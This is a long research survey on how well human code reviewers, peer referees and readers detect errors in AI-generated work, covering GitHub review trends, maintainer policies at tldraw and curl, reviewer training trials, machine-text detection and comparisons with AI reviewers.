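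Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested which errors people notice in an explanation. Each of 800 online workers read one AI judgment about a moral situation, with its reasoning, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had left some explanations intact and altered others by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the intact explanations.

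This supports the earlier argument that reviewers overlook omissions because nothing on the page looks wrong. Some participants may also have considered the missing step too obvious to state. Six language models given the same task were also worst at detecting omissions. One prompt that asked specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but it also caused false alarms on half the intact explanations.

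The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "might" or "definitely". Participants reported errors in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Tone hardly affected how much they agreed with the judgment or trusted the system. These averages are too low to cover only the flawed explanations, so they seem to include the intact ones. Part of the drop could therefore be fewer false alarms. But the effect was largest for missing steps, so a confident tone probably hides some real errors.

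A model's answer can also include a numerical confidence rating. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,364 people answered questions before and after seeing a model's answer. The answer alone raised their accuracy by 6 percentage points and their confidence by 11. When the answer came with the model's confidence rating, accuracy rose by 7.5 points and confidence by 16. The rating therefore widened the gap between the gains in confidence and accuracy from 5 points to 8.5.

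*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested model responses that disputed a false statement, often indirectly or mixed with agreement. Most of these responses did not reliably convince crowdworkers that the statement was false. A reviewer who relies on the tone of a model's text may therefore miss objections in it as well as errors.

Experiments on code suggest one way clean presentation could help an error go unnoticed. *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort*, an eye-tracking study of programmers, found that misused capital letters and misused declarations drew more attention than the rest of the code. A model that follows the conventions gives reviewers fewer such places to stop. The study did not test whether reviewers then look harder at the logic or simply finish sooner.

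### The missing experiment

An experiment testing whether experience with human errors helps with machine errors must vary the reviewer's experience, who really produced the work, and whether the work is correct. None of these experiments varies all three, and there appears to be no published code review experiment that does. The Microsoft experiment comes closest because it included reviewers at every level of seniority, but it varied only the note's description of the author. Wen and colleagues used real machine errors and scored every judgment, but they did not compare evaluators of different ability, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

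The missing experiment would start with a set of tasks that both people and a current model have attempted, some successfully and some not. The errors should be ones that the people or the model made while attempting the tasks. An error that a researcher plants in a model's code is a human error, so catching it doesn't show that a reviewer can catch the model's own. Labels should vary independently of the true author, so that each piece sometimes carries the right label, sometimes the wrong one and sometimes none. Reviewers would have a realistic time limit, and would have to point to the error as well as reject the work, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise appear to catch every error.

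These invented results show what it would look like if experience carried over only partly:

| | Wrong human work accepted | Wrong machine work accepted | Correct work accepted, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reviewers | 55% | 55% | 85% |
| Experienced reviewers | 25% | 45% | 85% |

Experience prevents 30 false acceptances per 100 wrong pieces of human work, but only 10 per 100 wrong pieces of machine work. Experienced reviewers accept 45% of the wrong machine work, and inexperienced reviewers accept 55%. If experienced reviewers accepted 25%, their old skills would carry over fully. If they accepted more than 55%, experience would be making them worse, which could happen if they relied on cues that are misleading for machine work. A study that tested only experienced reviewers could not show whether their skills had become less useful or machine errors were harder for everyone.

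The experiment is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point difference in this example at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need nearly 200 judgments for each of the four combinations of reviewer and wrong work. If every reviewer judged four wrong pieces of each kind, they would need about 50 new and 50 experienced reviewers, and somewhat more in practice because one person's judgments resemble each other. Each reviewer would work for a little under three hours if they also judged an equal number of correct pieces and spent ten minutes on each piece. Researchers would need to measure experience with AI separately, because a senior engineer who reads a model's code every day has had a chance to learn its errors too.

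## How code reviewers behave in practice

Participants in an experiment know that researchers are watching them, whereas GitHub's public records cover months of ordinary work. The records show who reviewed a pull request, what the reviewer wrote and whether they approved it. But they don't show whether each pull request was correct, because nobody goes back later to check every one.

### More approvals, fewer comments

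Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. The 11,429 reviews date from January to July 2025 and come from public projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
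|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose most between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. But the median reviewer contributed only 17 reviews, so a tenth is one or two, and a few prolific reviewers supply much of the data in each tenth. Between the first and second halves, approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

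The approval rates look low because a GitHub review can consist only of comments, as more than half of these did. One person can also review the same pull request several times. Two rounds of comments followed by an approval give an approval rate of one in three, and one round followed by an approval gives one in two. The rate could therefore rise because pull requests needed fewer rounds of comments, even if reviewers eventually accepted the same ones.

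### Trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have relaxed because they had learned that the agents' code was usually good. They may have had too much to read, since the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Or they may have habituated, meaning that after repeated exposure to similar work they scrutinized it less, regardless of its quality.

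The researchers favour the explanation that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points left 0.48 fewer comments per review than before, while those with a stable rate commented about as much.

Fewer comments could just as well reflect earned trust, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. Approvals also tend to come with few comments, so someone who approves more often will probably comment less on average even if they still read every line. The longer wait is also ambiguous, because the records don't show how much of it the reviewer spent reading.

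Reviewers are unlikely to have approved agents' work more often simply because they became more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' work 30.7% of the time and people's work 37.8% of the time. By June, the rate for people's work had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' work was about 10 points higher. Only 26 reviewers had enough data for a comparison within the same person, so the monthly figures partly reflect changes in who was reviewing.

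The rise was therefore specific to agents, but that is also what we would expect if the agents had improved, and all four of the main ones received updates during 2025. Two further checks don't settle the matter:

- Yu and colleagues tested whether approval followed a reviewer's experience or the calendar, and found that experience mattered more. But a person's review count and the date always rise together, so 17 reviews can hardly separate them.
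- People who reviewed more than one agent became more approving of Codex, Copilot and Devin by similar amounts (9 to 10 points). This could mean that the reviewers changed, or that the three agents improved at a similar pace.

Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code, and they say that rising approval would be rational if the agents improved. Counting how many approved changes later needed a fix would help, but that number could also fall just because the code got better, as in the earlier example of the improved machine.

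### The wording of the comments

Reviewers who put little effort into a review might write vaguer or more repetitive comments. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) looked for this in 10,104 inline comments from the same reviewers. It measured how varied the vocabulary was, how evenly words were distributed within a comment, how often reviewers referred to specific code, and whether they requested something, for example with a question mark or a word such as "rename".

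None of the four measures declined steadily, and the average comment stayed at about 17.5 words. So reviewers wrote fewer comments, but those comments were about as specific as before. This is only weak evidence against habituation, because half of the comments had 11 words or fewer, which leaves little room for a decline to show.

The researchers also used a language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning. By this measure, a reviewer's later comments differed from their earlier ones more than they would have if the comments had come in random order, and each reviewer drifted in a different direction. The researchers interpret this as a change in personal style, but a shift in subject could produce the same drift, because people tend to review related code changes in the same weeks. A program that used these numbers to guess whether a set of comments came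 from the second half of a reviewer's work was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "second half".

Approval also tended to change before comments became more or less specific, so a team that monitored the wording of comments for early signs of a shift would probably notice it only after approval had changed.

The two papers also differ on people's pull requests. The first reports that approval declined, while the follow-up reports no clear direction. The safer conclusion is that approval rose for agents' pull requests but not for people's.

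### Fewer changes merged without review

Agarwal and colleagues found a trend that seems to go the other way. They examined pull requests from 2,860 GitHub projects with both human and AI authors. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as the steady rate for human pull requests. The median time to merge an agent pull request also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026, while the median for human pull requests rose from about five hours to eight.

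A minority of projects accounted for the high early figure. In the median project, almost every pull request received a review in every month, regardless of who wrote it. Projects that skipped reviews seem to have done so selectively. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

The findings depend heavily on who counts as a reviewer. The table shows who took part in reviewing a project's merged pull requests, averaged across projects over the whole period.

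| Who took part | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No human reviewer | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The "author" of an agent's pull request is usually the developer who told the agent what to do. Whether agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's depends on how that developer is counted. If the developer counts as an independent reviewer, 65.5% of agents' pull requests had an independent review, compared with 48.0% of people's. If the developer counts as the author, the figure for agents drops to 25.4%.

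Both choices are defensible, but the second is more useful for judging the risk of false acceptance. Because the developer did not write the code, they may well notice a mistake in it. But if they misunderstood the task, they will have passed that misunderstanding on to the agent and will find it hard to notice.

The averaging method also matters, because the 34.5% in the table gives every project equal weight and includes the early months, while the 14% pools all pull requests at the end of the period. A pull request leaves the "no review" group as soon as any human reviews it, even the developer who ran the agent. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the movement to more changes getting a review at all, and only a little to more people taking part.

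### Whether the two studies conflict

Agarwal and colleagues describe their trend as the opposite of the habituation that Yu and colleagues reported. But one study measures whether anyone reviews a change, and the other what reviewers do during a review. The two studies also overlap only from May to July 2025.

Both trends could hold at once. Suppose a project merges 100 agent pull requests a month. At first it reviews 50 of them, with an average of 1.01 comments each, and later it reviews 86, with an average of 0.79. The total number of comments rises from about 50 to 68, even though the average per review falls.

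The first trend might help cause the second. If a project starts reviewing routine changes that it used to merge unread, its reviewers will see more easy cases, so they will approve more and comment less even if they are just as careful as before. Yu and colleagues found that the median size of pull requests barely changed, but size is only a rough guide to difficulty. Neither study checked the code for errors, so neither shows whether false acceptances became more or less common.

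### What practitioners say about polished code

To explain trends like these, Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads by programmers about code review. They had a language model label the themes in a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026, then identified by hand the causes and effects the writers described.

In these accounts, reviewers read code less closely when it looks clean and idiomatic, so they catch fewer errors. One writer warns that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", and another says that reviewers "pattern-match against 'looks professional' and approve faster". On this view, a quick approval reflects reduced attention rather than code that was easy to check.

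Some practitioners react the opposite way. One treats the agents' changes like the work of an overconfident junior programmer and reads "every line like it's a puzzle". Agarwal and colleagues suggest that people become more sceptical after seeing a model's output vary between runs. In an eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, participants also spent longer on code labelled as AI-written.

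All of this evidence is testimony, and as with the mathematicians' remarks about AI-written proofs, striking failures are easier to remember than unremarkable successes. Some of the writers sell review tools. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that language models may have written all or part of some documents. A model asked for an article about reviewing AI code could easily produce the argument about polish without anyone having observed it, so some of the 3,100 documents may not reflect anyone's experience. The researchers therefore present the mechanism as a hypothesis for others to test.

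### Surveys of reviewers

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at Microsoft in July and August 2026 and interviewed 24 others. Between 242 and 317 respondents per question compared the problems they now faced with those they had faced before AI-assisted programming.

| Problem in code review | More often now | Less often now |
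|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The code broke conventions of style or architecture | 33% | 34% |
| The description did not give the needed context | 20% | 47% |

The last two rows cover things a reviewer can see quickly, which have stayed the same or improved. Subtle errors and authors who can't explain their own changes have become more common. Judging by these answers, a good description is weaker evidence than it used to be that the author understood the change.

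An author's track record may also have become less useful. One interviewee used to review changes by reliable colleagues less rigorously, but now gives every change "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code". Other interviewees said they couldn't tell how much of a change the author had read. In the experiment at the same company by Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, however, engineers still rated code higher when the note named a senior author. Rank may influence reviewers more than they think, or the interviewees, who review a lot of code, may differ from other engineers.

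The respondents answered from memory, and the survey covered one company and had a response rate of 9%. People who have read that AI code is subtly wrong may also be more likely to notice such errors. But 78% of those asked said that using AI for review had improved the quality of their reviews, so the respondents were not simply hostile to it.

A smaller survey by the publisher LeadDev covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. In *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*, Kerner (2026) reports that 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58% said reviewers understand the intent rather than every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones,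 and 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look.

CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies conclude that human reviewers can't cope. The survey also has no pre-AI figures for comparison. The experienced reviewers Gonçalves and colleagues observed also sometimes settled for a shallow understanding of changes.

Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for its 2026 report. It found that 96% do not fully trust AI-generated code, though few programmers would say they fully trust anyone's code. Only 48% said they always verify AI-generated code before committing it, and 38% said it takes more effort to review than a colleague's code.

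### Maintainers who changed their rules

Open-source maintainers receive work from strangers, so they have relied especially heavily on signs of care. In January 2026 Steve Ruiz announced that tldraw, a drawing and whiteboard project, would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. In a notice quoted in *Death by a Thousand AI Pull Requests*, he wrote that some of the AI-generated ones were "formally correct", but most misunderstood the codebase or gave misleading context, and their authors rarely followed up.

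tldraw did not ban AI. Ruiz (2026), in *Stay away from my trash!*, says that the project already accepts code written with AI and that he writes code with it himself, so he thinks attempts to recognize AI code miss the point. The new rule sorts contributions by who sent them. That spares the maintainers a flood of changes to read, but it also shuts out careful newcomers, who have no standing with the project yet. AlternativeTo's *tldraw pauses external contributions, citing rise in low-quality AI code* reports that the measure was to last until GitHub offered better controls over who can contribute, and that outsiders could still report bugs and join discussions.

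Vulnerability reports for curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations, show how quickly a cue can change its meaning. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, used to offer rewards for such reports, but language models made convincing ones easy to write. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk from October, Stenberg (2026) examines one in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the crash had never happened. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards and moved its reports from the platform HackerOne to GitHub. It returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards (*curl security moves again*, 2026).

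The reports then improved, and the share that turned out to be real vulnerabilities returned to about 15–16%, according to the summary of Stenberg's April post in daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. When asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the rewards may also have put off people who were only after money, but many other large projects, including Linux and Firefox, noticed the same improvement, which supports Stenberg's explanation.

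Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that false reports were "practically gone" by October. All of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI, and he could generally tell from their language and length. A maintainer who had learned in 2025 to reject any report that sounded like a chatbot would now reject reports of real vulnerabilities.

Many of the new reports describe a real bug but wrongly call it a vulnerability. In November, Anthropic's scanning program sent curl 45 findings. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, counted five confirmed vulnerabilities so far and considered almost all the rest ordinary bugs. Reports now often include code that triggers the problem, which Stenberg welcomes. A maintainer can run that code, whereas old reports of invented crashes offered only a description.

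The improvement has not reduced the work, because a plausible report takes longer to assess than an absurd one. The curl project announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3 (Feedbagel, *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*). For a time in October, about ten new reports arrived each day. The project then decided to handle reports of low and medium severity in public so that outsiders could help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes this change entirely to the volume of reports.

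AI-assisted pull requests to curl rose steeply in the autumn, and their quality was "not always top notch", according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Some contributors pasted in long machine-written explanations, and he suspected that they did not understand the changes they were submitting. The project responded by limiting each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

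## Whether reviewers can be retrained

Few reviewers have had formal training. Of the 119 early-career medical researchers in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, only 19 had learned how to peer-review a paper, although all had signed up for a reviewing exercise. Most reviewers pick up their cues on the job, from human work. When those cues stop working, the obvious remedy is to teach new ones, and trials on human work give some idea of how much teaching can achieve.

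### A day's training for referees

By far the largest trial took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, where about 600 reviewers agreed to take part. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) disguised three published reports of clinical trials and put nine major and five minor errors into each. After reviewing the first paper, one randomly chosen group attended a one-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a clinical trial, a second received the same material as a self-study package, and a third received no training. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months after the training and the third about six months later.

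*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%, in the first paper they reviewed. The table shows the averages after training.

| Training | Major errors found in the second paper, out of nine | Major errors found in the third paper, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
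| Self-study | 3.14 | 3.37 |

Training at first helped reviewers catch roughly one more error per paper. By the third paper the gain had shrunk to about half an error and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for earlier performance and multiple comparisons. About four in five trainees had expected their reviews to improve, so trainees' opinions are a poor guide to whether a course works.

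Training changed reviewers' recommendations more than the number of errors they found. Each paper contained nine major errors and should have been rejected. On the third paper, 91% of the self-study group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group, and this gain lasted. But the trial included no sound papers, so we can't tell whether training made reviewers better at recognizing bad work or just harsher on all papers.

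The error counts probably understate what reviewers can do, since someone who has found three fatal flaws has little reason to look for a fourth. But that doesn't explain the results of the reviewers who didn't reject the papers, because they found fewer errors than those who did. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed that the assignment of patients to treatments was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

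Later trials have been little more encouraging. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a summary from an organization that reviews medical evidence, covers ten randomized trials up to April 2022 and concludes that training may have little or no effect on the quality of reviews. Its figure for error detection (3.25 errors out of nine with training, 2.7 without) comes from a single trial and appears to be the *BMJ* result for the third paper. Emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist barely changed how completely the papers reported their methods.

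Longer courses might help more. Schroter and colleagues cite observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews, though people who choose such training may differ in other ways. All ten trials in the Cochrane review predate ChatGPT, so they measure how well reviewers learn to find errors in human work.

### One instruction for code reviewers

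A single instruction helped code reviewers much more than a day's training helped referees. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers, most of them professionals, to review 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website. The researchers had planted two vulnerabilities. The code wrote a user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

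One group received no special instructions. The other three groups learned that the researchers were interested in security problems, and two of these also had to work through a checklist. The table gives the share of each group that found each vulnerability, calculated from the study's counts.

| Instructions | Developers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 3% | 21% |
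| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Developers found 12% of the vulnerabilities without the instruction and 54% with it, about four and a half times as many. Braz and colleagues describe this as an eightfold increase because they compare the odds.

The developers' comments help explain the gap. One who missed the password had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security", the same habit that Microsoft reviewers in Bacchelli and Bird's study complained about in their colleagues. The only person in the ordinary group who found the password worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs. So the developers already had some of the skill, and the instruction directed it at security.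 The instruction couldn't replace missing knowledge, though. In every condition for which reasons are available, several developers said they hadn't known enough to recognize the flaws.

The checklists added no significant benefit. This is surprising for the tailored one, which listed only points relevant to the code. More than half of the developers who used it still missed the password. A developer with a checklist may know to check what a program logs, but still has to notice that a particular line logs a password.

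Like the *BMJ* trial, this experiment had no clean version of the work, so it can't show how many harmless lines the instruction would lead people to flag. It also didn't test whether people looking for security problems overlook other bugs. The instruction worked because the researchers knew which category of error was present. A project could ask reviewers of AI-written code to look for command injection or hidden failures, but nobody has tested whether this produces a similar gain, or whether the effect lasts after reviewers have read the same instruction many times.

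### Learning to recognize machine text

Much of the research on retraining concerns a different skill, telling whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) first tested 780 untrained workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The workers had to identify the source of stories, news articles and recipes, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time. They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2, but only 49.9% when they came from its successor, GPT-3.

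Another 1,170 people received one of three short trainings before judging GPT-3's texts. Written advice on what to look for raised accuracy to 52%. Three practice texts with answers and explanations raised it to 55%, and three pairs of human and machine texts on the same prompt raised it to 53%. Only the improvement from the practice texts was statistically significant, and only when results for all three kinds of text were combined.

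The practice texts did change what people paid attention to. In samples of their written reasons, the share of remarks about content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%. A retraining programme for reviewers would be designed to produce this shift, but accuracy hardly improved. Measuring only what reviewers commented on would therefore have overstated the training's success.

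More practice with feedback may help. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts and picked the one written by a human. Those told after each pair whether they were right became significantly more accurate and better at judging their own ability. Jakesch and colleagues had found no such benefit from feedback on personal profiles, but their participants saw one profile at a time and couldn't compare two directly.

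The best results come from people who had no training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired readers to judge 300 English nonfiction articles, half of them machine-written. Four people who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, were barely better than chance. Five who often used them for writing or editing identified an average of 92.7% of the machine articles in the first batch and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

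This is good evidence that some people can do the task, but weaker evidence that experience taught them how. The researchers found one excellent reader by chance, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. Heavy users might also be people who already paid close attention to prose.

### Why knowing the author isn't enough

Suppose a referee could identify machine-written papers perfectly. If 70% of the human papers and 70% of the machine papers were correct, a paper from either group would be equally likely to be correct. Knowing whether a human or a machine wrote a paper helps the referee judge correctness only if the two groups have different base rates, or if the referee then checks each group differently. By late 2026, AI had played a part in every security report to curl, and some described real vulnerabilities, so knowing that AI was involved could not separate those reports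 from the rest.

The clues also go out of date. Russell and colleagues' readers relied heavily on words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The reader who relied on them most, and who had never used Claude, caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles but then only 80% of Claude's. Another reader took informal writing as a sign of a human author. That reader caught between 87% and 100% of the machine articles in the first three batches, but only 17% when the articles came from OpenAI's newer o1-pro, and none when the researchers prompted o1-pro to sound human. The reader wrongly flagged almost no human articles in those last two batches, and would not have noticed the failure because the missed articles looked human.

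Some readers also mistook human writing for machine writing. The reader who struggled with Claude wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in that batch and 12% overall. If that reader screened 100 submissions, 20 of them machine-written, the overall rates imply about 18 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, so more than a third of the accusations would be false. The majority vote wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles, but it needed five skilled readers for every text. The human articles came from professional American publications such as *National Geographic*, so the experiment didn't measure how often these readers would wrongly accuse someone writing in a second language.

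### Training on machine errors

Few trials have trained people on a model's actual mistakes. No published trial appears to have trained code reviewers, referees or proof graders this way and then counted how many incorrect pieces of work they accepted.

The closest research studies ordinary users of language models. Several groups have written software that finds types of question a model often gets wrong and describes each type in words, so that people can learn when to distrust the model. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked why this approach has not fully succeeded. They grouped the questions in two datasets by their existing labels and found sizeable groups on which the model often failed. So there are patterns to teach, which is more encouraging than Schneier and Sanders's account of errors at seemingly random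 times. Stringham and colleagues conclude that teaching could work but needs better automatic ways to find the patterns and a better measure of success. For that measure, they propose testing whether people can use the patterns to predict when the model will fail.

Reviewers who know that a model is weak at a type of task can choose which submissions to read closely, but that knowledge doesn't help them find the faulty line.

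A classroom study, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), comes closer to reviewing. Students prompted an AI system to write code, and the course platform sometimes inserted a small, realistic bug into its answer. The students then had to find and repair the bug, with feedback. The study compares how they handled these planted bugs with how they handled the model's own. This is useful for anyone building exercises, because practice on planted bugs would be of little value if students handled them quite differently. But the research questions concern the students' immediate responses, repairs and opinions, not whether the practice makes them better at catching bugs later.

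### What a retraining programme could teach

The evidence in the other sections suggests some habits worth teaching, though researchers have tested few of them as training. In the table, "proposed" means nobody appears to have tested whether teaching the habit reduces false acceptance.

| Part of the programme | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a named kind of error | Tested on human code | Developers found 54% of the vulnerabilities instead of 12% |
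| Find the hardest step first | Proposed | Referees often found the gap there in failed AI proofs |
| Open a sample of references | Proposed | Compulsory lookup helped an AI reviewer |
| Run the failure paths | Proposed | Such tests expose faults that ordinary tests miss |
| Fix criteria before reading | Proposed | Ready-made checklists added little |
| Practise on seeded errors with prompt feedback | Partly tested | Feedback improved recognition of machine text |

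When checking proofs, reviewers could combine finding the hardest step with rewriting the argument. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had a language model split each proof into short modules, each listing its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument between them. The model then checked each module separately. In one Olympiad proof, a lemma established that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step used the lemma as if it had shown that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The two statements sound similar, but the set {1, −2} satisfies only the first. The checker caught the difference once the two statements were side by side.

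On 100 research papers with known errors, this method found more of the errors than asking the model to read each paper whole. A human referee could likewise copy out the assumptions and conclusion of the decisive lemma. People don't have a model's difficulty with long inputs, but by page 30 they do forget exactly what was established on page 8. No one has tested whether the exercise would help them.

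Fixing criteria in advance means writing down what a correct answer must contain before seeing the submission. For a function that checks logins, the list might include what should happen when the database is down. This is meant to catch omissions, which the participants in Park and colleagues' experiment noticed much less often than contradictions. The checklist results are discouraging, but those reviewers were using someone else's list. Reviewers who write their own have to work out the problem first, which might be the source of any benefit. Most reviewers don't have time to do this.

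*Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* proposes calibrating referees on test manuscripts, which would measure how well they spot faulty methods and missing controls. For machine-made work, the practice material should contain real model errors. Barkallah and colleagues have already turned the June First Proof results into a set of 16 AI proofs with 24 errors marked by experts, and they also used an existing set of 200 AI proofs in which every step is labelled. Researchers built these sets to test software, but referees could practise on them too. The practice material should also include correct proofs, or trainees will learn to reject everything. It would need replacing with each generation of models, since cues such as unusually short functions can stop working when a new model comes out.

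An alternative is to change the reviewers' tools. After design sessions with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43, JetBrains proposes in *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) that review software mark the risk of each segment of a change, so that reviewers know where to focus. JetBrains makes programming tools, so it has an interest in this solution. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggest software that highlights contradictions in a model's explanations. A risk marker is also a new cue, so someone would have to check that the segments it marks as safe contain fewer errors.

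### Rare errors and seeded ones

Training alone may not be enough as models improve and errors become rarer, because people search less well for things they rarely find. If only one submission in 100 is wrong, a reviewer can read for weeks without finding an error.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Volunteers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. The rare tools were no harder to see, but the volunteers had learned that the answer was nearly always "no" and stopped looking sooner.

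Airport security has the same difficulty, because hardly any bags contain a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener finds out immediately whether they caught it, which almost never happens with real bags. The added images also show screeners threats more often and let the airport measure how many each screener misses.

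A project could do the same with seeded errors. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 submissions are wrong. Adding 100 faulty submissions would raise the share to 10%, or 110 out of 1,100. If reviewers behaved like Wolfe's volunteers, they would then miss 16% of the real errors instead of 30%, or 1.6 instead of 3. The project would have to do 100 extra reviews to catch between one and two more real errors. That is worthwhile when a review takes seconds, as with luggage, but clearly not when it takes an hour.

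Occasional practice would take less work. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with many targets and full feedback made people more willing to report a target afterwards, when targets were rare again. People who are more willing to report a target also raise more false alarms. A few submissions with planted faults each month would still let a team estimate how often its reviewers accept faulty work, which can't be estimated from the records of ordinary reviews. The team would have to tell reviewers that some faults are planted and make sure that none of these reach users.

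The comparison with X-rays is also loose. Reading a proof is slow and deliberate, whereas the volunteers glanced at pictures and pressed a key. Fleck and Mitroff reported in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct a hasty answer, though some of it remained in later experiments with more complicated images. Code reviewers can also correct themselves. The effect is most likely to matter when they decide whether to read a change closely, and no study appears to have measured it there.

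### AI reviewers as a partial substitute

If people are hard to retrain, software could take over some of the checking. The most thorough comparison of human and AI reviewers so far is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected the original referee reports on 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, and had three AI models review the same manuscripts. Forty-five scientists from matching fields then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms on whether each was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

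| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Each paper's best human referee | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Each paper's worst human referee | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The three AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human referee, but more of their correct points were important. On the combined measure, all three beat the worst referee, and GPT-5.2 also beat the best one by a statistically significant margin.

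Two features of the study's design may have favored the AI reviewers. The AI reviewers could raise at most five points per paper, while the human reports averaged nearly nine and included small requests that lowered their share of significant points. The researchers regard the limit as a handicap for the AI reviewers, but it also forced them to choose their best points. The AI criticisms also followed a fixed format, a claim followed by supporting quotations, so the scientists could probably tell which ones were machine-generated, and the neat formatting may have made those criticisms look better supported.

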